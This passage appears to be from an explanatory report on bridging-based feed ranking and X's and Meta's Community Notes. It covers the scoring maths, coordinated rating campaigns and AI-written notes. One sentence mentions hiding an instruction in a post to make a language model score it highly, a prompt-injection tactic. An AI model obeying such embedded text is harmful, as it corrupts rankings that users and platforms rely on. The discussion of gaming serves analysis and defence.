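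Much less is known about how errors vary with a post's politics. Stray and colleagues give accuracy figures for each quality but don't break them down this way. A designer can run a basic check by swapping the party names in a few hundred posts and comparing the scores. If "Democrats are ruining this town" scores 0.8 for hostility and "Republicans are ruining this town" scores 0.6, the ranking favours one side. The check won't catch every bias, because the two parties' supporters also differ in what they write about and how.

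### The end of the Perspective API

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. The announcement makes no exception for the bridging attributes, which are part of the same service. After December, nobody outside Google will be able to rerun the two Perspective-based rankings exactly.

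Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can still compare new tools with it. They find no adequate replacement. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service uses fixed categories, and the company can change the underlying model at any time. These tools also detect harmful content, not curiosity or compassion. A designer who wants to score those qualities could prompt a language model or train a new classifier on the human ratings behind Jigsaw's, some of which are public. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts and using models that anyone can download and keep in a fixed version. That would prevent unannounced changes, but it wouldn't make the scores more accurate.

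### Inserting or replacing posts

Reordering can't help much if the platform supplies few posts worth promoting. Three of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested therefore brought in posts from elsewhere. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed. Diverse Approval replaced every post about politics or social issues with one that had passed its test. Add News kept every post and added stories from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of what a person saw each day.

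This method needs a constant supply of new posts, so somebody has to choose the sources. For Challenging Stereotypes, the team asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest some, searched Twitter for more, and dropped those that rarely produced suitable posts. That left 139 Facebook pages and groups, 413 Twitter accounts and 95 Reddit communities. A resident with 50 followers has no chance of getting onto such a list, and may lose her place in the feed to a national news outlet. From mid-November 2024, Diverse Approval also filtered out city and state politics. That made sense in a national experiment, but on the town's network it would remove the argument the designers want to improve.

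A feed can be unbalanced even when its sources are balanced. Add News drew a quarter of its stories from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. It then picked the stories most similar to what each person's feed had shown before, and did not check the balance again. The stock of posts can also become outdated. In January 2025 the process that rated posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed for about two weeks, and people saw posts more than three days old.

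### Reducing the weight of extreme accounts

Ranking systems can also score accounts instead of individual posts. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes the approach behind Northwestern's feed, which gave less weight to politically extreme users. The researchers tested it during the 2024 election in an experiment with 2,000 American partisans on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the redesign did not hurt participants' overall experience.

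To penalise posts from extreme accounts, a designer needs to estimate how extreme each account is, perhaps from whom it follows or what it has posted. The ranking can then handle pictures and sarcasm that a text classifier would misread. But extreme views are different from hostile behaviour, so the penalty may fall on a polite pacifist with very unusual opinions and miss a moderate who insults people all day. It can also apply to posts that have nothing to do with politics, and it puts some opinions at a disadvantage simply for being unpopular.

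The method can make a feed more representative, but only up to a point. If 5% of users write half of all political posts, giving their posts a weight of 1/19 would reduce their share of the total to 5%. A lower weight would make them less visible than their numbers warrant.

### Posts and accounts made to game the score

When a score determines who gets an audience, people will try to raise their own scores. Diverse approval is vulnerable to accounts that pretend to belong to the other side. In the earlier example, nine fake blue accounts could lift the partisan post above the compromise proposal by approving the partisan post. Using hostile votes to push the proposal below the partisan post would take 67 fake blue accounts. The fake accounts must first vote like real blue users so that the software puts them in the blue group, which takes effort but is not very difficult.

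Simpler tricks can fool text classifiers. "I respect my neighbours, and I'm honestly curious why they want criminals to run this town" combines the language of respect and curiosity with an insult. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so a writer can be polite for a paragraph and abusive afterwards. Someone might also hide an instruction in a post telling a language model to rate it highly. When a ranking inserts posts from approved sources, the obvious way to exploit it is to become an approved source. An extreme user who loses reach can open a new account.

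None of the experiments described here shows how common such tricks would become. Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of a few thousand people, and almost everyone who wrote the posts in those feeds was outside the study and had no reason to adapt. The researchers hope that ranking a whole platform this way would lead politicians and journalists to write more constructively. Some of what looks like gaming would be welcome, because politicians who drop insults just to reach more people still make their posts less hostile. Fake voters bring no such benefit, so a platform that relies on diverse approval should deal with them first, for instance by counting votes only from accounts with a long history of ordinary use.

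## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Community Notes uses diverse approval to decide whether to show a note, so it has to deal with fake supporters. It doesn't use that approval to rank posts. Unlike Polis, which sorts people into groups, it places each rater on a line based only on how they have rated other notes.

### From a draft note to a label on a post

1. A contributor writes a note on a post, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors need six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. They have to earn the right to write notes and can lose it. Since July 2025, outside developers' AI programs have written notes too.
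2. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. Some come across the note while using X, and others respond to a notification or look through a feed of notes that need ratings.
3. About once an hour, the software recalculates the scores from the whole history of ratings, which now covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.
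4. A note that passes every test waits for a short time, usually less than an hour, while more ratings come in. If it still passes, X shows it under the post.
5. The note can disappear and reappear as its ratings change. Two weeks after its creation, X locks its status.

A note that has neither passed nor clearly failed has the status "needs more ratings", and most notes never leave it.

### The core model

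In the 2021 pilot, a note passed if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so one large or well-organised camp could get its notes through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, which uses a technique called matrix factorization. Imagine a huge table with a row for every rater, a column for every note and most cells empty. Matrix factorization looks for a few numbers per row and per column that reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. Film services have used it to predict what a customer will like. In Community Notes the equation is

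predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the overall mean, a baseline for how readily raters call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is high for people who rate most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note intercept, the number that decides whether X shows the note.
- f_u and f_n are the rater factor and the note factor. They stand for viewpoint, and their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side.

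Nobody tells the software who is left-wing or right-wing. It estimates all these numbers from the ratings.

The note intercept measures the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus* that once the raters' numbers are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. On a graph with the raters' factors along the bottom and their ratings up the side, the line's slope is the note factor, and its height at factor zero, minus the baseline, is the note intercept. A high intercept means a rater with no leaning either way would probably find the note helpful.

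Suppose the baseline is 0.2, every rater has a factor of +0.7 or −0.7, and all are equally lenient.

| | Raters at +0.7 | Raters at −0.7 | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 raters, all giving 1 | 10 raters, all giving 0 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.30 | No |
| Note B | 50 raters, averaging 0.9 | 50 raters, averaging 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.65 | Yes |

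For note A, the equation has to give 1 on one side and 0 on the other:

0.2 + i_n + 0.7 f_n = 1
0.2 + i_n − 0.7 f_n = 0

For note A, adding the two lines gives 0.4 + 2i_n = 1, so i_n is 0.3. For note B, the sum is 0.4 + 2i_n = 1.7, so i_n is 0.65. Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for display at 0.40, so X shows note B but not note A, even though note A has the higher average and would have passed the old 84% rule. Recruiting more supporters on the same side wouldn't help note A, which would still score 0.3 with 9,000 raters at +0.7 instead of 90.

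At the other end, a note with an intercept of −0.08 or lower counted as "not helpful". Everything in between needed more ratings.

### How the penalties hold scores down

The calculation for note A works only because both sides rated it. Suppose hundreds of raters at +0.7 call note C helpful and nobody at −0.7 rates it. The only constraint is then i_n + 0.7 f_n = 0.8. An intercept of 0.8 with a factor of 0 fits the ratings, and so does an intercept of 0 with a factor of about 1.14. We can't tell from the ratings whether the note is broadly helpful or just pleases one side.

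The software settles this with regularization, a penalty for large numbers. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the squared intercepts and 0.03 times the squared factors. This penalises an intercept five times as heavily as a factor of the same size, so the software attributes support to viewpoint where possible. Note C gets an intercept of about 0.23 and stays hidden. If the two penalties were equal, its intercept would be about 0.54 and X would show it, although nobody on the other side had seen it.

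Regularization also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing. In simplified form,

note intercept = average support × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings and average support is what remains of them after subtracting the baseline, leniency and viewpoint. Note B's average support is 0.65. With seven ratings from each side it scores just under 0.40, and with eight from each side it scores 0.42 and passes.

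After the first round of scoring, the software discards some raters and scores the notes again. In the 2022 version, it kept raters only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the provisional results and any notes they had written had done well enough. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They exclude careless raters, but also anyone who often disagrees with the outcome for good reasons.

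### What X has added since 2022

The core model has changed little. In 2026 it still has one viewpoint axis, the same two penalties and a display threshold of 0.40, though the threshold for "not helpful" is now −0.05. Laprevotte and Selvam and colleagues describe several further tests:

- The note factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A now fails this test as well.
- At least four raters on each side of zero must have found the note helpful, and sometimes more.
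- The software recalculates the score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the result is too low, the note has to wait for more ratings.
- It looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike and can drop their ratings.
- It also uses the reasons raters give, for instance that a note is inaccurate or abusive.
- Since November 2025 a second model, the Gaussian scorer, has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has had a first look.

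These additions matter a good deal. When Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and ran it on recent data, only 59% of the notes X had published met both core conditions, an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor within the limits. Part of the gap comes from the reconstruction, which matches X's scores only moderately well. Still, the equation is now more useful for understanding how the system works than for predicting what will happen to a particular note.

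### Disputes that do not follow the main axis

With a single axis, the model can bridge only one divide. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more axes as the number of contributors grew, but X has not done so. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra axes might pick up differences in taste, such as in humour or tone, and that the software would then require agreement across those differences too.

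The single axis is whichever divide best explains past ratings, which may not be the divide that matters. *Community Notes* (2026), an opinion by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives an example from a technical expert. A country may have a prominent divide between liberals and conservatives, but its contributors may rate notes mostly by whether the post supports a particular football star. The software would then look for agreement between his fans and everyone else, and a note that only liberals liked could pass if some of them were fans.

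The Board worries most that majorities on both sides of the axis may agree on something false or harmful about a minority. A note with the same approval rates as the earlier post blaming a town's minority for crime (80% among reds and blues, 2% among the minority) would have an average approval of 0.72. If the minority sits in the middle of the red–blue axis, the note's intercept is about 0.52 before penalties, which is well above the threshold. Because of this risk, the Board recommends extreme caution in countries where several divides, such as religion, language and caste, overlap.

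### Accurate notes that one side rejects

The model measures agreement, so a note's accuracy affects its score only if raters care about accuracy. Suppose note D is accurate, but one side gives it an average rating of 0.95 and the other 0.15. Its intercept is 0.35, so the note stays hidden and the false post appears without a correction.

In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview, X staff argued that a correct note may not be worth showing if it doesn't inform people. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, added that such a note could do harm if readers thought it was biased and trusted other notes less as a result. Jay Baxter, the engineer who led work on the algorithm, said that people who disagree about most things can often agree on a concrete correction, such as that a video of a bombing is two years old and from another conflict. He thought polarized topics may even get better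 notes, because only a well-written and well-sourced note can satisfy both sides.

Coleman's argument is reasonable for readers who have made up their minds, but someone new to an issue could learn from note D even if committed partisans would dismiss it. Hiding such notes also gives politicians a perverse incentive to make the false claims their supporters are most attached to, because those are the least likely to be corrected.

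### Notes with too few ratings

Good notes may also fail because too few people rate them in time. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that passed every core test except the intercept threshold. Of these, 34% had high enough average support that they would pass if they received more ratings of the same kind. Many won't get them, since 44% of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old had received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

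Simulations also suggest that sparse ratings are a serious problem. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated notes and raters with known properties and ran X's public code on the resulting ratings. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the truly helpful notes. With a realistic number of ratings per note, it missed 30–40% even when no rater was biased or dishonest, and over 80% when raters differed widely in how lenient they were. A note counted as truly helpful if its assigned intercept was above 0.40, so these figures measure how well the algorithm recovers the intercepts assigned in the simulation. They don't measure how many accurate notes X hides.

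Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as the evidence for five notes X has already published. The measures include how much support and opposition came from each side. On data from November 2025 to August 2026, this would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. When X picked people at random to rate notes, 86% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 91% for the notes X published. So the penalty delays some decent notes, but removing it would lower the average quality of published notes.

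### Coordinated rating

Hiding a note takes less effort than getting one published. If note B has only 16 ratings and a score of 0.42, one "not helpful" rating from someone in the middle of the axis lowers the score to 0.39 and hides the note. In Laprevotte's tests on the existing system, a single established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could get only 4% of their targets published.

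Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes the clearest real case. During the 2024 British election, five accounts worked together to protect 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. They posted notes saying that no note was needed, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets unhelpful. Afterwards, an unusually high proportion of the visible corrective notes lost their helpful status.

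Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and neither party's press office nor X replied to its questions. The accounts' objections were sometimes valid, and they often failed to make notes disappear. It is hard to know how many notes would have disappeared anyway, because a prime minister's tweets attract many genuine partisans during an election. But the accounts' identical wording and near-total opposition to corrections make coordination hard to doubt.

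Some campaigns recruit raters openly. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had become visible about three hours after the post, and it lost its helpful status about a day later. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. Raters recruited this way may well have been real people giving their real opinions, so software that detects fake accounts would not necessarily stop them.

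Truong and colleagues simulated larger campaigns, in which some raters marked down every helpful note from one side. When these attackers made up about 20% of all raters, none of the targeted notes appeared, while other notes were unaffected. When raters were polarized and mostly rated their own side's notes, or mostly the other side's, as few as 5% could be enough. The filter for bad raters failed because it compared them with a consensus that the attackers were numerous enough to shift. Indicator says its findings align with these results, but the simulated campaigns were far larger than the one it describes. In mid-2025, 5% of X's raters would have been more than 50,000 people. Five accounts can matter only because they concentrate on a few tweets, each with a limited number of ratings.

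Getting a bad note published requires support that seems to come from both sides. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, simulated attempts to do this using ratings up to January 2025. In the simulation, 100 invented accounts could acquire a wide range of apparent viewpoints by choosing how to rate earlier notes. Fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, or 7.0% using only the viewpoints the invented accounts had reached. The cost was about $30 a note. In rare cases a "not helpful" rating could raise a note's score, because a rater with an extreme viewpoint can tilt the line fitted to the note's ratings so that it is higher in the middle.

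Those figures are for the core model without X's other protections. The researchers also developed a new protection, which X has adopted. The software calculates a second score from ratings that X requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them about, so if X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts. As described, this check can only stop a note from appearing, so it doesn't help an accurate note that a group has voted down, as happened in the British case.

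### What outsiders can check

X publishes the scoring code and, every day, the notes, ratings and contributor records. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download them, run the scorer and compare the results with what X displayed. The designers used only public data so that outsiders could do this. Baxter said that they ruled out using likes or other activity on X because they could not release that data. Outsiders can't check X's feed in the same way because they can't see its weights.

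Publishing the Community Notes code and ratings has already helped improve the system. According to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), public criticism of slow notes prompted X's scoring pilot that November. Openness also helps attackers, who can study the same material, though X delays the release of ratings by 48 hours. Selvam and colleagues still favour openness because researchers also need it to find weaknesses.

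Outsiders can't tell from the data who is behind an account, or whether one person controls several. They must also trust X to pick the raters for its random samples fairly. They can check that X applied its rules to the recorded ratings, but not that the ratings were honest.

Meta based its version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads on X's algorithm but discloses much less than X does. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, contributors must rate ten notes before their ratings count, they can choose only "helpful" or "not helpful", and a note's status locks two weeks after publication. The page links to the published notes, but Meta says there only that it is working out how best to share information about how notes are chosen for display. Six months earlier, Meta had told the Oversight Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's, but the Board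 itself had by then received only summary figures, in confidence. Meta also declined to give an exact number of helpful ratings that a note needs, saying the algorithm was too complex for that.

Truong and colleagues report that TikTok's similar feature, Footnotes, also gave outsiders no access to its data or algorithm. If outsiders suspected a campaign like the British one was happening on TikTok or Meta's platforms, they would have no ratings to examine.

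X's staff also say they have no override button. Lucas Neumann, who designed much of the product, said in the 2024 interview that the company had never changed the status of an individual note. Coleman said that a bad note is the system's fault, and that he would rather take the whole system down and fix it than remove the note. The only exception is for notes that break X's rules.

X's promise not to override individual notes protects contributors against an owner who dislikes a particular correction. Anyone can partly check this promise by rerunning the scorer on the public data, because a note that X had secretly removed should still pass. But X can still influence what people see through the tests it writes, and a slightly higher threshold or a stricter filter could hide thousands of notes at once. X says that it publishes the scorer's code whenever it deploys an update, so anyone could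 run the old and new versions on the same ratings and list the notes that a change had removed.

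## What Community Notes has achieved in use

Rerunning X's scorer can confirm that a note qualified to appear under a post, but not that it helped. A note helps only if it is accurate, readers believe it, and it appears while the post is still spreading.

### Effects on the spread of misleading posts

In an early experiment, X showed notes to some users and withheld them from others. Users who could see the notes liked and reposted misleading posts 25–34% less. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that this result doesn't measure how much notes reduce a post's overall spread. Someone who decides not to repost also keeps the post from their followers, some of whom would have passed it on.

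The researchers therefore compared whole posts. Between March and June 2023 they tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note, recording views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts that never got a visible note. They chose the weights so that the average followed the same path as the real post until the note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the gap between the real post and its synthetic control over the next 48 hours.

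That gap can be expressed as a percentage of engagement after the note appears or over the post's whole life. Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears and ends with 1,300, while its synthetic control goes from 1,000 to 1,600. The note has halved the later reposts, from 600 to 300, but cut the total by only 19%. In the study, notes reduced reposts by 46%, likes by 44%, replies by 22% and views by 14% after they were attached. Over the posts' whole lives, the reductions were 12%, 13%, 7% and 5.5%.

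Most of the difference between early and late notes comes from how much spreading is left to prevent.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44% | 12% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 39% | 4% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% | 2% |

The last column comes from dividing the total fall by the later fall. A note added within the first two days discourages the people who see it almost as well as an early one would, but the longer it takes to appear, the fewer people are left to see it. Notes added after that may backfire slightly. In the slowest group, later views were 14% higher than expected and replies 27% higher, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post.

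This was not a randomised experiment, so posts whose notes passed may differ from posts whose notes failed. The results held up well in checks, though. When the researchers pretended that each note had arrived an hour earlier, they found no effect during that hour. Chuai and colleagues used a different method for the same months and estimated that later reposts fell by 46% to 55%. Neither study shows that readers changed their minds, because some may have still believed a post but been embarrassed to share it.

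### Trust, accuracy and feelings between groups

Readers trust notes more than bare warnings that a post is misleading. Laprevotte attributes this largely to notes explaining what is wrong. If so, the finding is stronger evidence for including explanations than for having a crowd write them, since a professional could write the same ones.

The evidence that notes are accurate is good but narrow. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. Claims about vaccines are much easier to check than a rumour about this morning's vote count, because large trials and health agencies have already settled many of the facts.

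None of these studies measured whether notes make people on opposite sides dislike each other less, and no published study seems to have done so. The nearest evidence is in the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, which reports that seeing notes makes users' own writing more reliable and reduces extreme sentiment. Milder language is a different outcome from warmth towards the other party, which *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* measured.

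Community Notes might either reduce or increase affective polarization. A note that both sides approved might remind readers that opponents can agree on facts. But contributors disproportionately flag posts they disagree with, so users may mostly experience notes as corrections from the other side. The case for Community Notes so far is that it gives users better information, and there is no evidence that it lowers affective polarization.

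### How many posts get a note, and how soon

X publishes about 9% of the notes that people and programs propose, but many proposed notes are poor or unnecessary. A better test is how often notes appear on posts that somebody else has already found to be false. Indicator looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found a visible note on 20.5% of those on X.

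Notes also tend to come late. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours from post to visible note, and studies in which about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by then. As a rough estimate, if a fifth of false posts get a note and each note prevents 12% of a post's total reposts, notes prevent a little over 2% of all reposts of false posts. If all those notes arrived within 12 hours, the figure would be about 5%. These estimates assume that posts with and without notes are equally popular and that the effects from 2023 still apply, but they help explain why, according to Laprevotte, a study of the programme's staggered introduction found only limited reductions in engagement with misinformation overall.

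### The rise of AI writers

Community Notes was short of writers before X introduced AI note writers. Indicator found that between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024, and the number mostly fell in 2025. Almost a third of all helpful notes came from 1% of authors. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA, 2025) found that the most prolific contributor in English appeared to be a bot-like account. It had submitted over 43,000 notes, mostly about crypto scams, and X published only 3.1% of them.

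In September 2025, X admitted the first official AI writers. Anyone can build one, but it has to pass automated quality checks before its notes reach raters, who see a label saying that AI wrote them. Columbia Journalism Review reported early on that eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes visible each day. By January 2026, Indicator put the AI share of helpful notes at about 18%. Indicator also found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

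Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes, disclosed in September that X runs the largest AI writer, called the Community Writer, through several accounts. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an item written with Indicator's editors, calculated that six such accounts produced over 90% of AI-written notes that month and 55% of all notes rated helpful. Indicator had described the people behind AI writer accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, which turned out to be mostly wrong.

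The Community Writer works roughly as follows.

1. It collects posts on which users have requested a note or asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true.
2. A model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note and drops most of the rest.
3. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and draft notes. X trained one of them on what raters had found helpful in the past.
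4. Further models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike.
5. Once a submitted note has three or more ratings, another model can delete it if it looks likely to fail.

Over four weeks in June 2026, this process turned about 240,000 drafts into 40,000 submissions and 3,600 helpful notes. The Community Writer supplied 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown. Its notes used only 22% of ratings, partly because weak ones were deleted early. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note that survived, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

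X says AI-written notes add to those written by people, and the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the programme's first year. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. It may also mean that AI is replacing notes that people would have written. These figures don't show how many of those posts would have received a human note without AI.

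### Whether AI notes are better

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by Spence Purnell for the think tank R Street Institute, covers September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. AI notes needed 304 ratings for each one published, compared with 908 for human notes, but they did not reach a verdict significantly faster.

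These comparisons don't hold the posts constant. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, whereas people can write about anything. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, the reverse of R Street's result. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because they usually came later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average, at 0.21 against 0.18.

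On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This difference is the most useful finding for a system that depends on agreement. Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and less often called them argumentative. They also complained more often that a note wasn't needed, commonly because the AI had corrected a joke.

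Raters marked the AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, and none of these three studies had experts check whether the notes were true.

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built a bot for the 2026 midterms that looks for requests about US elections, gathers evidence and drafts notes. She approves the notes before they go to raters. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how hard checking can be when many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Even when an election official has already explained an incident, the bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the explanation somewhere it can read.

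A well-sourced note may still fail the rating process. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press updating its vote counts and presented the changes as evidence of fraud. Elon Musk, X's owner, helped spread the claim. The news agency, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed it. People and AI programs wrote notes, but no note passed the rating process. Writing notes faster does not solve this problem, because the delay comes from disagreement among the raters.

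### What remains of the crowd

AI notes have to pass the same scoring as human ones, so raters keep an important power. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on X shows that people value them. That is a fair defence against the charge that X simply publishes its own opinions. DiResta accepts that raters are still a real filter but argues that X has taken back much of the power it once gave users.

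Raters can reject a bad note, but they can only judge notes that have been written, and the Community Writer decides which posts to investigate, which sources to cite and how to word the correction. It also selects for agreement before any person is involved. The largest list of candidate posts contained 73% of those that went on to receive a helpful human note, and the model in step 2 cut this to 56%. Since that model predicts success with raters, it probably drops many false claims on which the two sides are unlikely to agree. This is a sensible way to save raters' time, but it strengthens the system's existing bias against correcting the most partisan falsehoods.

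Other writers can fill the gaps, and 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as other AI writers. But the others still compete on unequal terms. DiResta points out that X can run its own models and search its own posts without paying, while an outsider has to buy access. A newcomer also starts with ten notes a day and has to earn the right to submit up to 500.

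Human writers may also lose interest. The review of four years of research found that publishing a newcomer's first note made them 5% more likely to stay, so people whose notes are repeatedly beaten by a faster bot's may leave. A crowd that only rates notes can still provide some legitimacy, much as a jury does without investigating the crime. However, the comparison is weaker when a bot run by the platform's owner writes most of the notes.

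X's code lists the accounts that the Community Writer has used, so outsiders could easily compare how often those accounts' notes and other writers' notes correct each party or Musk himself. Any large difference would need an explanation, though it could reflect which accounts post more falsehoods.

### Meta's notes

Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with notes in 2025. About 200,000 people had signed up before testing began that March, according to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025). Heise online's *Meta extends "Community Notes" test to include ratings and notifications* reports that contributors had written about 15,000 notes by September 2025 and that 6% had appeared, which is only about 900 visible notes in the first six months.

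In September 2026, Meta announced a test of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. It said that its US programme now had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026) argues in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that these numbers are weak evidence of effectiveness. There is about one note for every 28 contributors, so most contributors have evidently never had a note published. Everyone who saw a note also saw a misleading or confusing post, and many others probably saw the post before the note appeared.

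Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the roughly 49 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried fact-checking labels in 2025. He explains the gap by saying that software could copy a fact-checker's label onto duplicates, while every copy needs its own note. This is no longer quite right, because a note can now spread to identical or nearly identical posts if enough contributors agree, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page. The two totals therefore may not count the same thing, and Meta has not published how many posts carry notes. Even so, each note would have to appear on about a thousand posts, on average, to match the European total.

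Under Meta's old American fact-checking programme, a "false" rating from a fact-checker also reduced a post's reach. Meta's notes carry no such penalty, but Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* observes that notes can still reduce reach indirectly, because people interact less with a post that carries one and the ranking software responds. Slaughter and colleagues' result for views on X fits this, but researchers can't easily repeat their study on Meta's platforms, because the method needs posts whose proposed notes failed and Meta publishes only the notes that succeeded.

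The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator collected 6,519 notes that appeared in the month before the election (*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, 2026). About a quarter were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, which is an improvement because Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag politicians' posts. But many of the political notes added opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts.

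### Notes and professional fact-checkers

In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said it expected notes to be less biased than fact-checkers and to work on a larger scale. It now says it labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the fact-checking programme. In laboratory studies, groups of as few as 15 people have identified misinformation as accurately as professionals. Laprevotte notes that during the 2022 midterms, the median professional fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

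However, notes and fact-checkers don't cover the same claims. Indicator's comparison found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time. That may be true, but users lost fact-checking before notes were ready to replace it.

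Several of the strongest critics are fact-checkers, who have an interest in the outcome because Meta has paid many of them for this work, but their arguments still deserve an answer. EFCSN (2025), the European fact-checkers' network, argues that a consensus-based system is badly suited to polarizing subjects, whatever the facts are. The Los Angeles case supports this argument. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, adds that Community Notes has no way to prioritize the most dangerous claims. Contributors may choose to address a fake photograph of a celebrity rather than a false cancer cure.

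*Las notas comunitarias de Meta y los riesgos para los derechos humanos*, by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, points out that the fact-checkers accused of bias never had the power to delete posts or punish users. Meta made those decisions. Fact-checkers could still be biased in choosing what to check, and people who distrust them may accept the same correction from a crowd with mixed views.

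Notes also depend on the professional fact-checkers that Meta is using notes to replace. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that notes on already documented misinformation were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other notes. DiResta's bot often can't work without reporters and fact-checkers. If Meta's withdrawal leads to fewer fact-checks, the notes will probably get worse.

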